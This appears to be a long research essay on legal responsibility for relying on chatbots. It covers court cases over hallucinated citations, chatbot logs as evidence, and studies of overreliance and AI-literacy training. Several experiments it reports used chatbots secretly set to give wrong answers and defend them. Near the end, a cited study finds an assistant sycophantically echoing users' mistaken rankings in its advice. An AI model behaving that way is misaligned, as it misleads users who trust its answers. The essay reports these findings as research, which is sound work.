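In *Everett J. Prescott, Inc. v. Beall* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine, the defendant, Timothy Beall, represented himself and filed several documents full of false citations. He explained that he had not realised his AI software "used example data, placeholders, and hypothetical cases". Judge John Woodcock believed him and imposed no fine, but called this Beall's "one and only warning" and required him to state in every later filing that he had personally checked each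 citation. Woodcock also wrote that courts must generally hold self-represented litigants to the same standards as lawyers, and that a lawyer who had filed the same documents would probably have faced sanctions.

New York's state courts have been similarly lenient. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that judges there dealt with false AI material in at least 13 cases in the year to February 2026. Six of those cases involved people without lawyers, none of whom received a large fine.

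A sample of 50 decisions that Charlotin lists from 31 March to 8 April 2026 shows a similar difference. Of the 35 self-represented litigants, 16 received only a warning or admonishment, but four had their cases thrown out. The database records no outcome for another nine. Of the 15 lawyers, four received only a warning or admonishment, while five had already received a heavier penalty, such as removal from the case or an order to pay costs. The sample is small, and some of the proceedings were unfinished.

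Fines on non-lawyers are fairly rare. By March 2026, Charlotin had recorded at least 24 self-represented Americans who had to pay a monetary sanction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. The Indiana Lawyer counted 294 American cases involving self-represented litigants in Charlotin's data for 2025.

Self-represented litigants who keep filing false citations after a warning can be fined as much as lawyers. In August 2025, Chief Judge Hala Jarbou of Michigan warned Paul Kimmel, a self-represented defendant, to verify his citations. He then filed dozens more that were fake or misrepresented. When she asked him to explain, he blamed editing mistakes and summaries he had found online, in a response that also contained misleading citations. She fined him $100 for each of 29 false citations and said she would double the rate each time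 he did it again, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *$2900 in Sanctions for AI Hallucinations in Filings by Self-Represented Litigant*.

In *Obi v. Cook County*, a 2026 case in Chicago, Judge Virginia Kendall had already overlooked at least 17 false cases, quotations and statements in one of the plaintiff's briefs. The plaintiff's next motion contained 13 more. Kendall struck the motion and fined the plaintiff $5,000, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *$5K Sanctions for "Egregious, Repeated, and Ongoing" AI Hallucinations*. The fine exceeded the $3,000 median for lawyers.

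Once a person has been warned, there is no need to ask what they should have known, because they do know. Even Kotchka fits this pattern. His sister's lawyers had used their own brief to point out the false cases in his, and he neither corrected it nor withdrew the appeal. But individual warnings are a slow way to teach the public, because each litigant learns about invented cases only after filing some. By then the other side has usually paid to discover them.

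### Breaking the rule and deserving blame

"You should have checked" can mean that a person broke a rule, or that they deserve blame for breaking it. *Candor, Accuracy, and Responsibility in Court Filings*, guidelines issued in January 2026 by the chambers of Magistrate Judge Jason A. Robertson, separates the two for litigants in a federal court in Oklahoma. Citing a single non-existent case may be a violation, and whether the person has done it before affects only the remedy. The Arizona judges made a similar distinction when they said that Kotchka's lack of legal training did not excuse him but did help them choose a suitable sanction.

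Courts don't always distinguish carelessness from dishonesty. The Arizona judges also found that Kotchka had acted in bad faith, because the state's law counts indifference to whether a claim has any basis as a lack of good faith. In ordinary language, someone who believes that a chatbot has found real cases is mistaken rather than indifferent. The finding is easier to defend for the period after his sister's lawyers had told him about the false cases. In *Sheerer*, the judges accepted that Panas had admitted his error, but then lectured litigants about telling the truth. A person who repeats a falsehood believing it is true has been careless, perhaps very careless, but has not lied. English judges make this distinction when deciding whether someone is in contempt of court.

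The distinction matters because some remedies require much less blame than others. A court that ignores an invented case is hardly punishing anyone, since a nonexistent case cannot support an argument. Ordering Kotchka to repay his sister for the work his citations caused is also fair without much blame, because one of them had to bear the cost and she had done nothing wrong. A fine is a punishment, so it should depend on what the person knew and how easily they could have found out. Permanently dismissing a claim that might have succeeded is harsher still, and is difficult to justify for a first mistake by someone who did not know the case was invented.

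A person's circumstances can matter even in deciding whether they broke Rule 11, because the rule requires only a reasonable inquiry. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the rule covers parties as well as lawyers, but accepted that what is reasonable for a client may differ from what is reasonable for an attorney. Jarbou quoted that decision before fining Kimmel. Judges who say that people without a lawyer are held to the same standard are therefore overstating it somewhat. But Kotchka and Panas would have failed any version of the standard, because they had made no inquiry at all.

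The duty in all these cases comes from filing a document in court. The tenant in Cardiff who reads a chatbot's answer and misses her deadline has not certified anything to anyone. In these rulings, the courts said a lot about what she must do if she later files a defence, but very little about what she should have known when she asked the chatbot.

### Could they have checked?

The best argument for treating non-lawyers differently is that lawyers can check a citation in minutes with a paid database that many other people cannot use. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, note that commercial providers can charge up to $100 for a single search. The official system for American federal court records charges by the page. Some lawyers have the same problem. Cheong and colleagues heard from one defence lawyer who could not afford Westlaw and relied on a free database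 that came with state bar membership.

The main free alternative in the United States is CourtListener, a non-profit's large but incomplete collection of court opinions. When Liu and colleagues tested AI systems that check citations, a CourtListener lookup failed to find 132 genuine citations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, wrongly flagged 66% of these as false. A person could easily make the same mistake of assuming that a citation missing from CourtListener is false.

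But that mistake is much less harmful than filing an invented case. A litigant who cannot find a case can leave it out without working out whether it exists. This may weaken their argument, which is a real disadvantage against an opponent with Westlaw. The gaps in free databases therefore explain why a self-represented litigant might file a thinner brief, but they do not excuse citing a case the litigant never found. Kotchka had not tried a public law library or looked at the free guides on the court's own website, so his case did not test how much a lack of access can excuse.

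Free sources can also expose many false quotations, since anyone who has the text of a judgment can search it for the quoted words. They are far less useful against misgrounding, where the case is real but does not support the point. Liu and colleagues describe a lawyer who cited a genuine Pennsylvania defamation case, *Blackwell v. Eskin*, for a requirement that the judgment never discussed. This problem is common. Of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database in October 2026, 933 involved a real authority that did not support what the litigant or lawyer had said, according to Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*

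| Error | What a free check can do |
|---|---|
| Invented case | Usually enough, if the litigant leaves out any case they cannot find |
| Invented quotation | Usually enough, if the full judgment is available |
| Real case, wrong meaning | Often not enough, because the litigant must understand the judgment |

A second AI tool might help, but its output needs checking too. Liu and colleagues planted errors in extracts from legal briefs and gave GPT-5, a model from 2025, access to search tools. It found 84% of the errors, but about six in ten of the passages it flagged were not planted errors. Claude Code, running a newer model, raised far fewer false alarms but missed more than a third of the errors.

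Demir gave models a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several descriptions matched the case it cited. When the right description was missing, six general-purpose models, most of them inexpensive, picked a wrong one between 38% and 86% of the time, although they could have answered that none was right. They saw only the citing passage, so a model that could read the cited case should do better. Still, a litigant who asks a second chatbot whether a case fits the argument may again be told that it does when it doesn't.

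Checking whether a case exists is easier in Canada, where a free database called CanLII covers every court and is generally complete for decisions since 2001, so an Ontario tribunal told a litigant in 2025 that it took only "a simple search on CanLII". Liu and colleagues argue that American courts cannot reasonably assume the same. They are right that a free American search often cannot prove a case is fake, although it can usually confirm that a well-known case is real.

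Canadian courts can be strict as well. In *Specter Aviation v. Laprade* (2025), a Quebec judge ordered Jean Laprade, who was 74 and had no lawyer, to pay C$5,000 for filing invented legal authorities. Laprade said he could not have defended himself without AI. The judge sympathised with his attempt to defend himself but held him responsible for what he had filed. The court had published a notice in 2023 urging lawyers and the public to be careful with AI, though a man fighting his first case may well have missed it.

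An English tribunal was gentler in *Harber v HMRC* (2023). Felicity Harber appealed against a tax penalty and supplied summaries of nine earlier decisions, which she said had come from a friend in a solicitor's office. None of the decisions was real. The tribunal accepted that she did not know this, or how to check them on its own website or other free legal sites. It dismissed her appeal on other grounds and did not penalise her for the false cases, but said that such citations waste time and public money.

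In Harber's case the free database existed, but she did not know how to use it. A court could solve much of that problem for invented cases by printing on its forms that AI tools invent cases, naming a free place to look them up and telling people to leave out any they cannot find. Someone who ignored that instruction would have a much weaker excuse than Harber did. The instruction would not, however, teach people to recognise when an AI tool has misstated what a real case means.

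### Chatbot conversations as evidence

People who use AI in a legal dispute may also need to know that their opponents could read what they type into it. Two American federal rulings from February 2026 reached different results on this.

Bradley Heppner, a businessman facing fraud charges, used Anthropic's Claude to work through his possible defence. His lawyers had not told him to do this. Federal agents seized the documents, and Heppner argued that they were confidential because he had prepared them to discuss with his lawyers. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff of New York disagreed. He ruled that the protection for conversations between lawyers and clients did not apply, because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to pass users' data to others, including the authorities. A separate rule protects material prepared for a court case, but Rakoff held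 that it did not cover work Heppner did without his lawyers' direction.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, an employment case in Michigan, the plaintiff had no lawyer and had used ChatGPT to prepare her case. Her former employer asked for records of that use, and Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused the request. In civil cases, the rule protecting material prepared for court covers work by the parties themselves as well as by their lawyers. He reasoned that she had not given up that protection by using ChatGPT, because it is a tool and typing into it is not the same as telling an opponent.

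The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because one was a criminal case against a man with lawyers and the other was a civil case brought by a woman without one. But to predict the results, a user would have had to know the difference between two legal protections, whether each applied to people acting alone, and what the privacy policy said. Ordinary users can't reasonably be expected to know all that. Even the public defence professionals whom Cheong and colleagues interviewed were all concerned about confidentiality, and said they would not enter information identifying a client into an AI system without formal approval or a strict security check.

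Knowing that chatbots make mistakes would not have helped Heppner. At most, it seems fair to expect people to know the simpler fact that a conversation with a chatbot is not automatically as private as one with a lawyer. People who have a lawyer can ask their lawyer about this before they type anything.

People without a lawyer may get worse answers from a chatbot if they are careful about what they tell it. Suppose an American tenant has sublet a room in breach of her lease and wants to know whether her landlord can evict her. If she tells a chatbot what she did, her question could become evidence against her. She could ask about subletting in general terms instead, but the answer would be more likely to miss something important about her own lease.

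## What do ordinary users know, and do they check?

Most Americans know that generative AI makes mistakes, and most who use it say they check its answers. In experiments, though, people often miss specific mistakes, including some they could have found with simple arithmetic. It is therefore much easier to argue that a user should have known that AI makes mistakes than that the user should have known about the one that caused the harm.

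### What people say they do

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people, matched to the US population by age, gender, race, region and income. About 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, 18% said it rarely does and 2% said it never does. Non-users were about as aware of mistakes as users.

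More than half of the respondents thought that generative AI makes typos and grammatical errors at least sometimes. Models rarely make such errors, so anyone who relies on typos as a warning sign will miss most false answers.

The survey also asked people to say in their own words whether, why and how they check results. Of the 890 respondents who gave valid answers, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do, while 24% said they rarely or never check. Only 25% mentioned comparing the results with other sources, such as a search engine or a website. The true share may be higher, because some people said they check without saying how. But others described reading the results for relevance, grammar or tone, which could easily miss a false statement.

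About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know. This saves time but, as Kelley and colleagues point out, misses errors that are hard to spot. The tenant in Cardiff would have had no reason to check under this approach, because nothing in the answer she got looked wrong.

Some people said they didn't check because they used AI only for entertainment or unimportant tasks, which is a good reason. Others stopped checking because the answers were usually right, or felt that checking defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time. One trusted AI "because it has access to the entire internet". Steven Schwartz, the lawyer in *Mata*, made a similar mistake when he took ChatGPT for a super search engine. Even a model that can search the web may misreport what it finds, and many web pages are wrong.

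These figures are self-reported, and people may exaggerate how careful they are. Three of the five authors work for Google, which sells generative AI and benefits if the public seems well informed. The results may still be right, but this is a reason to look for figures from other sources too.

The survey is also 18 months old, and the public has changed since. Kelley and colleagues cite Ipsos polling in which the share of Americans who said they never use AI tools fell from 26% to 17% in the five months to April 2026. They also cite a 2026 survey by the organisation Lean In, in which only 22% of women and 17% of men questioned AI's accuracy. This doesn't necessarily mean that awareness has collapsed, because a person can know that AI sometimes makes mistakes and still consider it accurate.

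Many respondents wanted to know more, and one asked, "What categories are more reliable?" Others asked how often AI is wrong and exactly how to check it. They knew that AI makes mistakes but not when it makes them or how to find them.

### Which failures come to mind

People who agree in a survey that AI makes mistakes may not think of this when using it. In August 2025, Li and colleagues asked 960 Americans to imagine using a fictional chatbot called Waso. Each participant read one of 24 situations, such as asking Waso about their legal rights in a dispute over property lines. Some read only the situation and described what could go wrong. Others also read about a failure (in this example, Waso cites a local law that doesn't exist) and judged how likely it was.

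When participants had to think of a failure themselves, 26.7% of the responses mentioned hallucination and 27.8% mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output. Some of the situations, such as writing a story, gave little reason to worry about false facts, so more people know about hallucination than mentioned it. But in real use, no survey question prompts people to think about failures. Participants had also explained their general opinion of what generative AI can do, and 54.8% of those explanations were entirely positive. One person described AI as "non biased and fact based".

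Participants rarely mentioned failures that begin inside the company, such as collecting data improperly or not being open about what a model can't do. Users learn about bad answers by seeing them, but they have much less chance to learn what a developer has left out of its product information.

The participants were unusually experienced. Of the 960, 93% used generative AI, and most of those users considered themselves proficient, so the general public would probably have thought of fewer failures. But some participants became more careful when the danger was obvious. One person had used AI for recipes before but, when asked to imagine cooking for a friend with a nut allergy, would not use it because "It could be life and death".

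Li and colleagues also asked who should deal with the potential harms of generative AI. Participants could name more than one group, and 48.9% named governments and regulators, 46.7% named AI companies and 11.6% named users. Those who named users often wanted users to verify AI output. The answers suggest that few people see users' care as the main protection. They don't show that the public would excuse a particular user for being careless, because the question was about preventing harm in general.

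### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A user who doesn't look anything up has to judge from the answer itself whether it is likely to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people do this. They showed 301 Americans 40 questions each, on subjects such as science and history, along with a model's answers, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old.

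The researchers compared every right answer with every wrong one and calculated how often people had rated the right answer higher. Guessing would score 50%. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% to 60%. The models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, scored 75% to 78%.

Longer explanations made participants more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the multiple-choice part of the study, participants also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Rejecting the model's answer did not help them, because they didn't know the subject and had nothing else to consult.

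This is bad news for people who check only what looks suspicious. Suppose a user checks the tenth of answers that seem most doubtful to her, and that every check works. If errors are rare and she is as good a judge as these participants, she will catch about 17% of the errors. Picking the same number of answers at random would catch 10%. (The calculation assumes that her ratings of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.)

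An important limitation of the study is that the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Current models would do far better, but that doesn't mean people have become better at spotting the errors that remain.

A user could instead ask the model how confident it is, but newer research shows that the answer can be unreliable. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models reported an average confidence of 88% but were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on difficult questions, where users most need a warning. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, while Claude Opus 4.6 had the confidence that best matched its results. Five of the models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating their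 confidence honestly. To interpret "I'm 90% sure", a user would therefore need to know which model gave the answer and how hard the question is.

### Errors that people could have found

The participants in that experiment mostly lacked the knowledge to correct the model. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people puzzles they could solve by thinking. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, not the tempting 10, as anyone can confirm by adding up the prices.

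The researchers ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total. In the first, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone, and 238 solved them with the option of consulting GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

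Some of those people would have fallen for the tempting answer without the chatbot, so the chatbot's effect on people's scores is a better measure of the harm. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Chatbot users were also more confident overall than people working alone (77% against 65%), and their confidence was not significantly lower if they had received more wrong answers.

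Motivation matters, but laziness alone doesn't explain why people accept a chatbot's wrong answers. In the third experiment, the researchers paid participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, the share of wrong advice that people rejected rose from 20% to 42%. That is a big improvement, but participants still accepted most of the chatbot's wrong answers, even with a reason to be careful and regular evidence that it was unreliable.

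These were short puzzles with errors designed to be tempting, so the exact percentages won't carry over to a question about a lease. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 people, mostly young adults, tasks closer to everyday use: ranking equipment for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarising a scientific article and planning a trip to Copenhagen. Participants used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to include plausible errors, such as wrong admission prices, and to defend them if challenged.

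The researchers recorded every click and keystroke. People who kept fewer of the errors tended to read the task carefully before starting and to edit what they pasted, while those who kept more of them often copied whole paragraphs, five or six times a minute. One group hesitated before asking the chatbot about the survival task, then accepted its wrong answer anyway. So having doubts is not enough if a person tries to resolve them only by asking the same chatbot. The study can't show that any of these habits caused the errors, and people had only 15 minutes for each task.

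People may also be less critical of work that looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with the company's chatbot Claude from one week in January 2026. When Claude produced something like a document or an app, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts during the conversation and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. They may have checked elsewhere, or the facts may have mattered less for those tasks. The study is still a useful addition to the surveys because it records what people did.

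### When the user leaves something out

A chatbot can also fail because the user doesn't know what to tell it. This was one of the main problems in a trial led by University of Oxford researchers and reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Between August and October 2024, the researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical situations, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

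The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
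| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people using chatbots were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues examined closely, the user's first message left out something important, and only seven of those users supplied more information later. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, about twice as often as users included one in their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, but only about a third were correct, and users were barely better than chance at picking the correct ones.

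The models also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A reasonable person given the second answer would have had no way of knowing about the first.

The three models are now out of date, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Better medical knowledge alone would not solve the problem, since the models could already name a relevant condition in nearly every case when given the full description. The researchers also repeated the test with AI-simulated patients in place of the human participants. The simulated patients did much better (60.7% named a relevant condition), so a developer that tests its product only this way could badly overestimate how well the public will use it.

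Knowing that AI makes mistakes would not have helped these participants work out which symptoms to mention. Similarly, the tenant in Cardiff could easily fail to tell the chatbot where she lives if she doesn't know that Wales has its own housing law.

### Do some people check less than others?

Kelley and colleagues found that demographic details such as age and income explained less than 4% of the variation in who trusts AI and who thinks it often makes mistakes. Attitudes mattered much more. People who found generative AI very or extremely useful had about a quarter of the odds of saying that it often makes mistakes, compared with people who found it useless. The survey measured beliefs and did not test whether older or poorer people are worse at catching errors.

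There is less evidence on education. Kelley and colleagues don't list it among their demographic questions. Shaw and Nave gave participants a two-minute test of reasoning, not education, and found that people with higher scores were less likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow them. Negligence law makes few allowances for adults who reason more slowly, so a strict duty to catch AI errors would most burden the people least able to meet it.

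Most of these studies took place in the United States or Britain, so they provide little evidence about other countries. Anthropic found similar behaviour across six languages, including Chinese, French and Japanese, with most habits varying by three percentage points or less. But people who choose to have long conversations with Claude are probably early adopters wherever they live, and may be more like each other than like other people in their own countries.

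### What this would support in court

The American survey could help a defendant prove that a user should have known AI makes mistakes. If 70% of the public knew this in May 2025, a court could fairly treat the user as having constructive knowledge of it, even if the user was among the 20% who thought mistakes were rare or never happened.

The same survey gives weaker support to a claim that the user should have checked. Most respondents said they check, which suggests that checking is normal, but a court would have to ask what kind of checking they do. Rereading the tenant's answer for tone would not have revealed that it described English law, so her failure to do so did not cause her loss.

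Different evidence is needed to show that she should have known this answer was wrong. The experiments mostly support her, because people who don't know a subject can hardly tell right answers from wrong ones by reading them, and their doubts don't reliably identify the errors. Unless something outside the answer warned her, such as a letter from the council giving a different deadline, it would be unfair to say she should have spotted the mistake.

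The puzzle experiments support the other side when the user had everything needed to find the error. Suppose the treasurer of a sports club asks a chatbot to divide the cost of a trip among 23 members, and sends out bills that are obviously too high to match the total. The treasurer could have found the error in a few seconds by multiplying the amount by 23 on a phone. Most people might have trusted the answer too, but Judge Learned Hand held in the tugboat case that a common habit can still be careless.

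A defendant might also argue that the user should have consulted a different source. This argument doesn't depend on the user being able to spot errors, and the medical trial gives it some support, since people who used their normal sources named more of the relevant conditions. But across all four groups, participants chose the right course of action in only 43% of their responses. Someone who relied on a chatbot and stayed at home when they needed a hospital might well have made the same decision after reading a trusted website.

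## Can users be taught to catch errors, and who must teach them?

Short courses have taught people to ask chatbots better questions, but have done much less to help them recognise plausible wrong answers. Even doctors with 20 hours of training in AI made worse diagnoses when a chatbot gave them wrong advice. Employers and schools have begun to teach AI literacy, but most people who use a chatbot at home have to teach themselves.

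### Why people stop looking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is evidence against it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with accurate gauges. Some students also had a computer aid that announced events needing a response, and they knew it was not perfectly reliable. When the aid failed to announce an event that the gauges showed, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges.

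Attention also fades when a system is dependable. In a 1993 study of "automation-induced complacency", Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked people to do several flying tasks while an automatic system monitored the engines. After about 20 minutes, people whose system's reliability stayed constant were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose system kept switching between high and low reliability. Chatbot users are usually busy with something else too, such as a dispute with a landlord.

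Rare errors are harder to find, even for people looking for them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

In 100 pictures, people would therefore miss an average of 3.5 tools at the higher rate and 0.3 at the lower one. They miss fewer tools when tools are rare, but they are about four times as likely to miss each one. If reading a chatbot's answers works similarly, a better model will leave its users with fewer errors overall but make them worse at catching each remaining error. A user who misses one of those errors may be no more careless than someone who caught the frequent mistakes of an older model.

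The remaining errors may also be less conspicuous. Obvious mistakes, such as miscounted letters, used to remind people that the software was fallible, but they are the easiest for developers to find and fix. A model that fails only on topics such as Welsh tenancy law doesn't give most of its users that reminder. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes a related problem. People normally start checking when something feels difficult, and a fluent, instant answer removes that feeling, especially for novices.

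A bad AI adviser can be worse than none. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports a 2026 experiment with a model that was usually wrong on the questions asked. People without AI answered 27% correctly and were willing to admit they didn't know 44% of the time. With AI, those figures fell to 9% and 3%. Paying people for accuracy raised the figures to only 16% and 8%. The researchers chose a poor model so that sensible trust in a reliable tool could not explain the result, although the participants may have had no reason to suspect that the model was so bad.

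### Doctors with 20 hours of training

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether doctors trained in AI would be misled by errors in its diagnostic advice. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional resources. For a random half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

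Physicians who received error-free chatbot recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received recommendations with errors in half of the cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The loss on the cases with errors was probably about twice as large, since the other half had none. Use of the chatbot was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

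In the trial, 20 hours of training on top of a medical degree did not protect the physicians from the AI's errors. Half of its recommendations were wrong, which should have made the errors easier to notice than the occasional mistakes of a good model. The training may still have helped, since every participant had taken the course and untrained physicians might have done worse.

Beginners are also vulnerable to AI errors. In a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading AI explanations made diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. Someone asking about their own rash has even less medical knowledge for spotting a bad answer.

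Knowing about AI may not help people judge their own work either. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 Americans to solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test with GPT-4o's help. Participants solved 13.0 on average, compared with 9.5 in a large earlier sample of people working without AI, so the chatbot had probably helped them a good deal. But they believed they had solved 16.5. The researchers found the same pattern in a second study of 452 people, whom they paid for judging their own scores accurately.

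Participants who reported more technical understanding of AI tended to overestimate their test scores by more. The effect was rather small, with a correlation of 0.21, so technical understanding accounted for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. The researcher Robin Welsch nevertheless calls it "a very striking effect" in *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a statement from the Finnish research institute HIIT. Participants also rated their own AI literacy, so those who overrated their scores may have overrated their knowledge of AI as well.

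In the same study, participants with higher literacy scores solved no more problems, and their confidence was no better a guide to which of their answers were right. This result is less publicised but matters more to the argument about blame, because it gives little support to a court's assumption that an AI-literate user would have spotted a particular error.

### What training has changed

The studies of literacy scores compare people who already differ from one another. Experiments that train one group and leave another untrained are better evidence of what teaching can do.

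In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested 36 final-year high school students in Estonia. About half spent around four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. The rest read only a general introduction. All the students then worked on eight maths puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT. Half of the recommendations were wrong.

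The students who had read the full text became more suspicious of the recommendations but no better at judging them. They accepted 49% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 37% of the correct recommendations, compared with 19%, a statistically significant difference. Overall, they made the right choice about 57% of the time, and the other group about 63%.

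Four minutes of reading is a weak test of education, and 36 students is a very small sample. Puppart and Aru also cite earlier trials with better results, including one in which a five-minute text made people less likely to accept wrong advice or reject correct advice. Those trials used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from a chatbot they already know.

Longer, practical teaching looks more promising. For *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils aged about 13 to 15 learned why language models make mistakes, then practised judging answers and improving their questions. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information needed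 to solve the problem.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used an incomplete prompt as it stood | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using one | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final mark out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The pupils who had attended also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. But the researchers assigned whole classes to the workshop instead of choosing pupils at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. Nobody knows whether the new habits lasted beyond two days.

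The workshop dealt with a mistake very like the Cardiff tenant's, whose question would be incomplete if it didn't mention Wales. But unlike the tenant, the pupils had each problem on paper and could compare it with the prompt. The workshop also didn't cover checking facts against outside sources, which she would need to do after getting a wrong answer.

Training can improve what users tell an AI assistant, but their mistakes can still affect its answers. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people rank items for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. Errors in their initial rankings spread into the assistant's advice and made their final rankings worse. After the participants were trained in prompting, the assistant copied fewer of their wrong rankings and gave better advice, but some errors still spread. All the participants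 received some form of training, so part of the improvement may have come from practice.

Some training has mainly changed how people rate their own AI literacy. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people role-played a language model going through its training. Afterwards they rated their own AI literacy higher than a control group of 133 did (55.2 against 51.4). Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups. Such ratings are weak evidence of skill. Clerc and colleagues found practically no correlation between pupils' marks and what they reported about their knowledge and views of AI.

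A course could instead teach people where a particular model tends to fail. An earlier attempt had not made people more accurate, and *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) investigates why. It concludes that models do fail in patterns common enough to be worth teaching, so better lessons might still work. But the lessons would need frequent revision because findings about language models go out of date quickly.

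### Warnings and other help on the screen

Most people will never take a course in AI literacy, but developers can reach every user through the screen. They can show warnings, sources or signs of uncertainty when people are deciding whether to trust an answer.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of how people respond to AI output. It distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and acting on it, which researchers often combine. Most of the studies recorded only whether people relied on the AI. If reliance falls, users may have found the errors, or they may have begun to distrust everything, as the Estonian students seem to have done.

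The warning under the chat box that ChatGPT can make mistakes has done poorly in trials. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three cases that each fitted two diagnoses. After each student chose one, a message attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time when they also saw a prominent warning and 15.3% of the time when they did not. Both figures are low, so these students were already sceptical and the warning had little room to lower the rate. Because both diagnoses fitted each case, the trial measured willingness to take advice and could not measure whether anyone caught an error.

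*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested warnings against false content in two experiments with a total of 1,223 Americans. Participants read a misleading article, written with ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. ChatGPT's standard disclaimer affected neither people's trust in AI nor the article's influence on their reasoning. A longer passage explaining why AI text can be biased or invented lowered trust but did not significantly reduce the article's influence.

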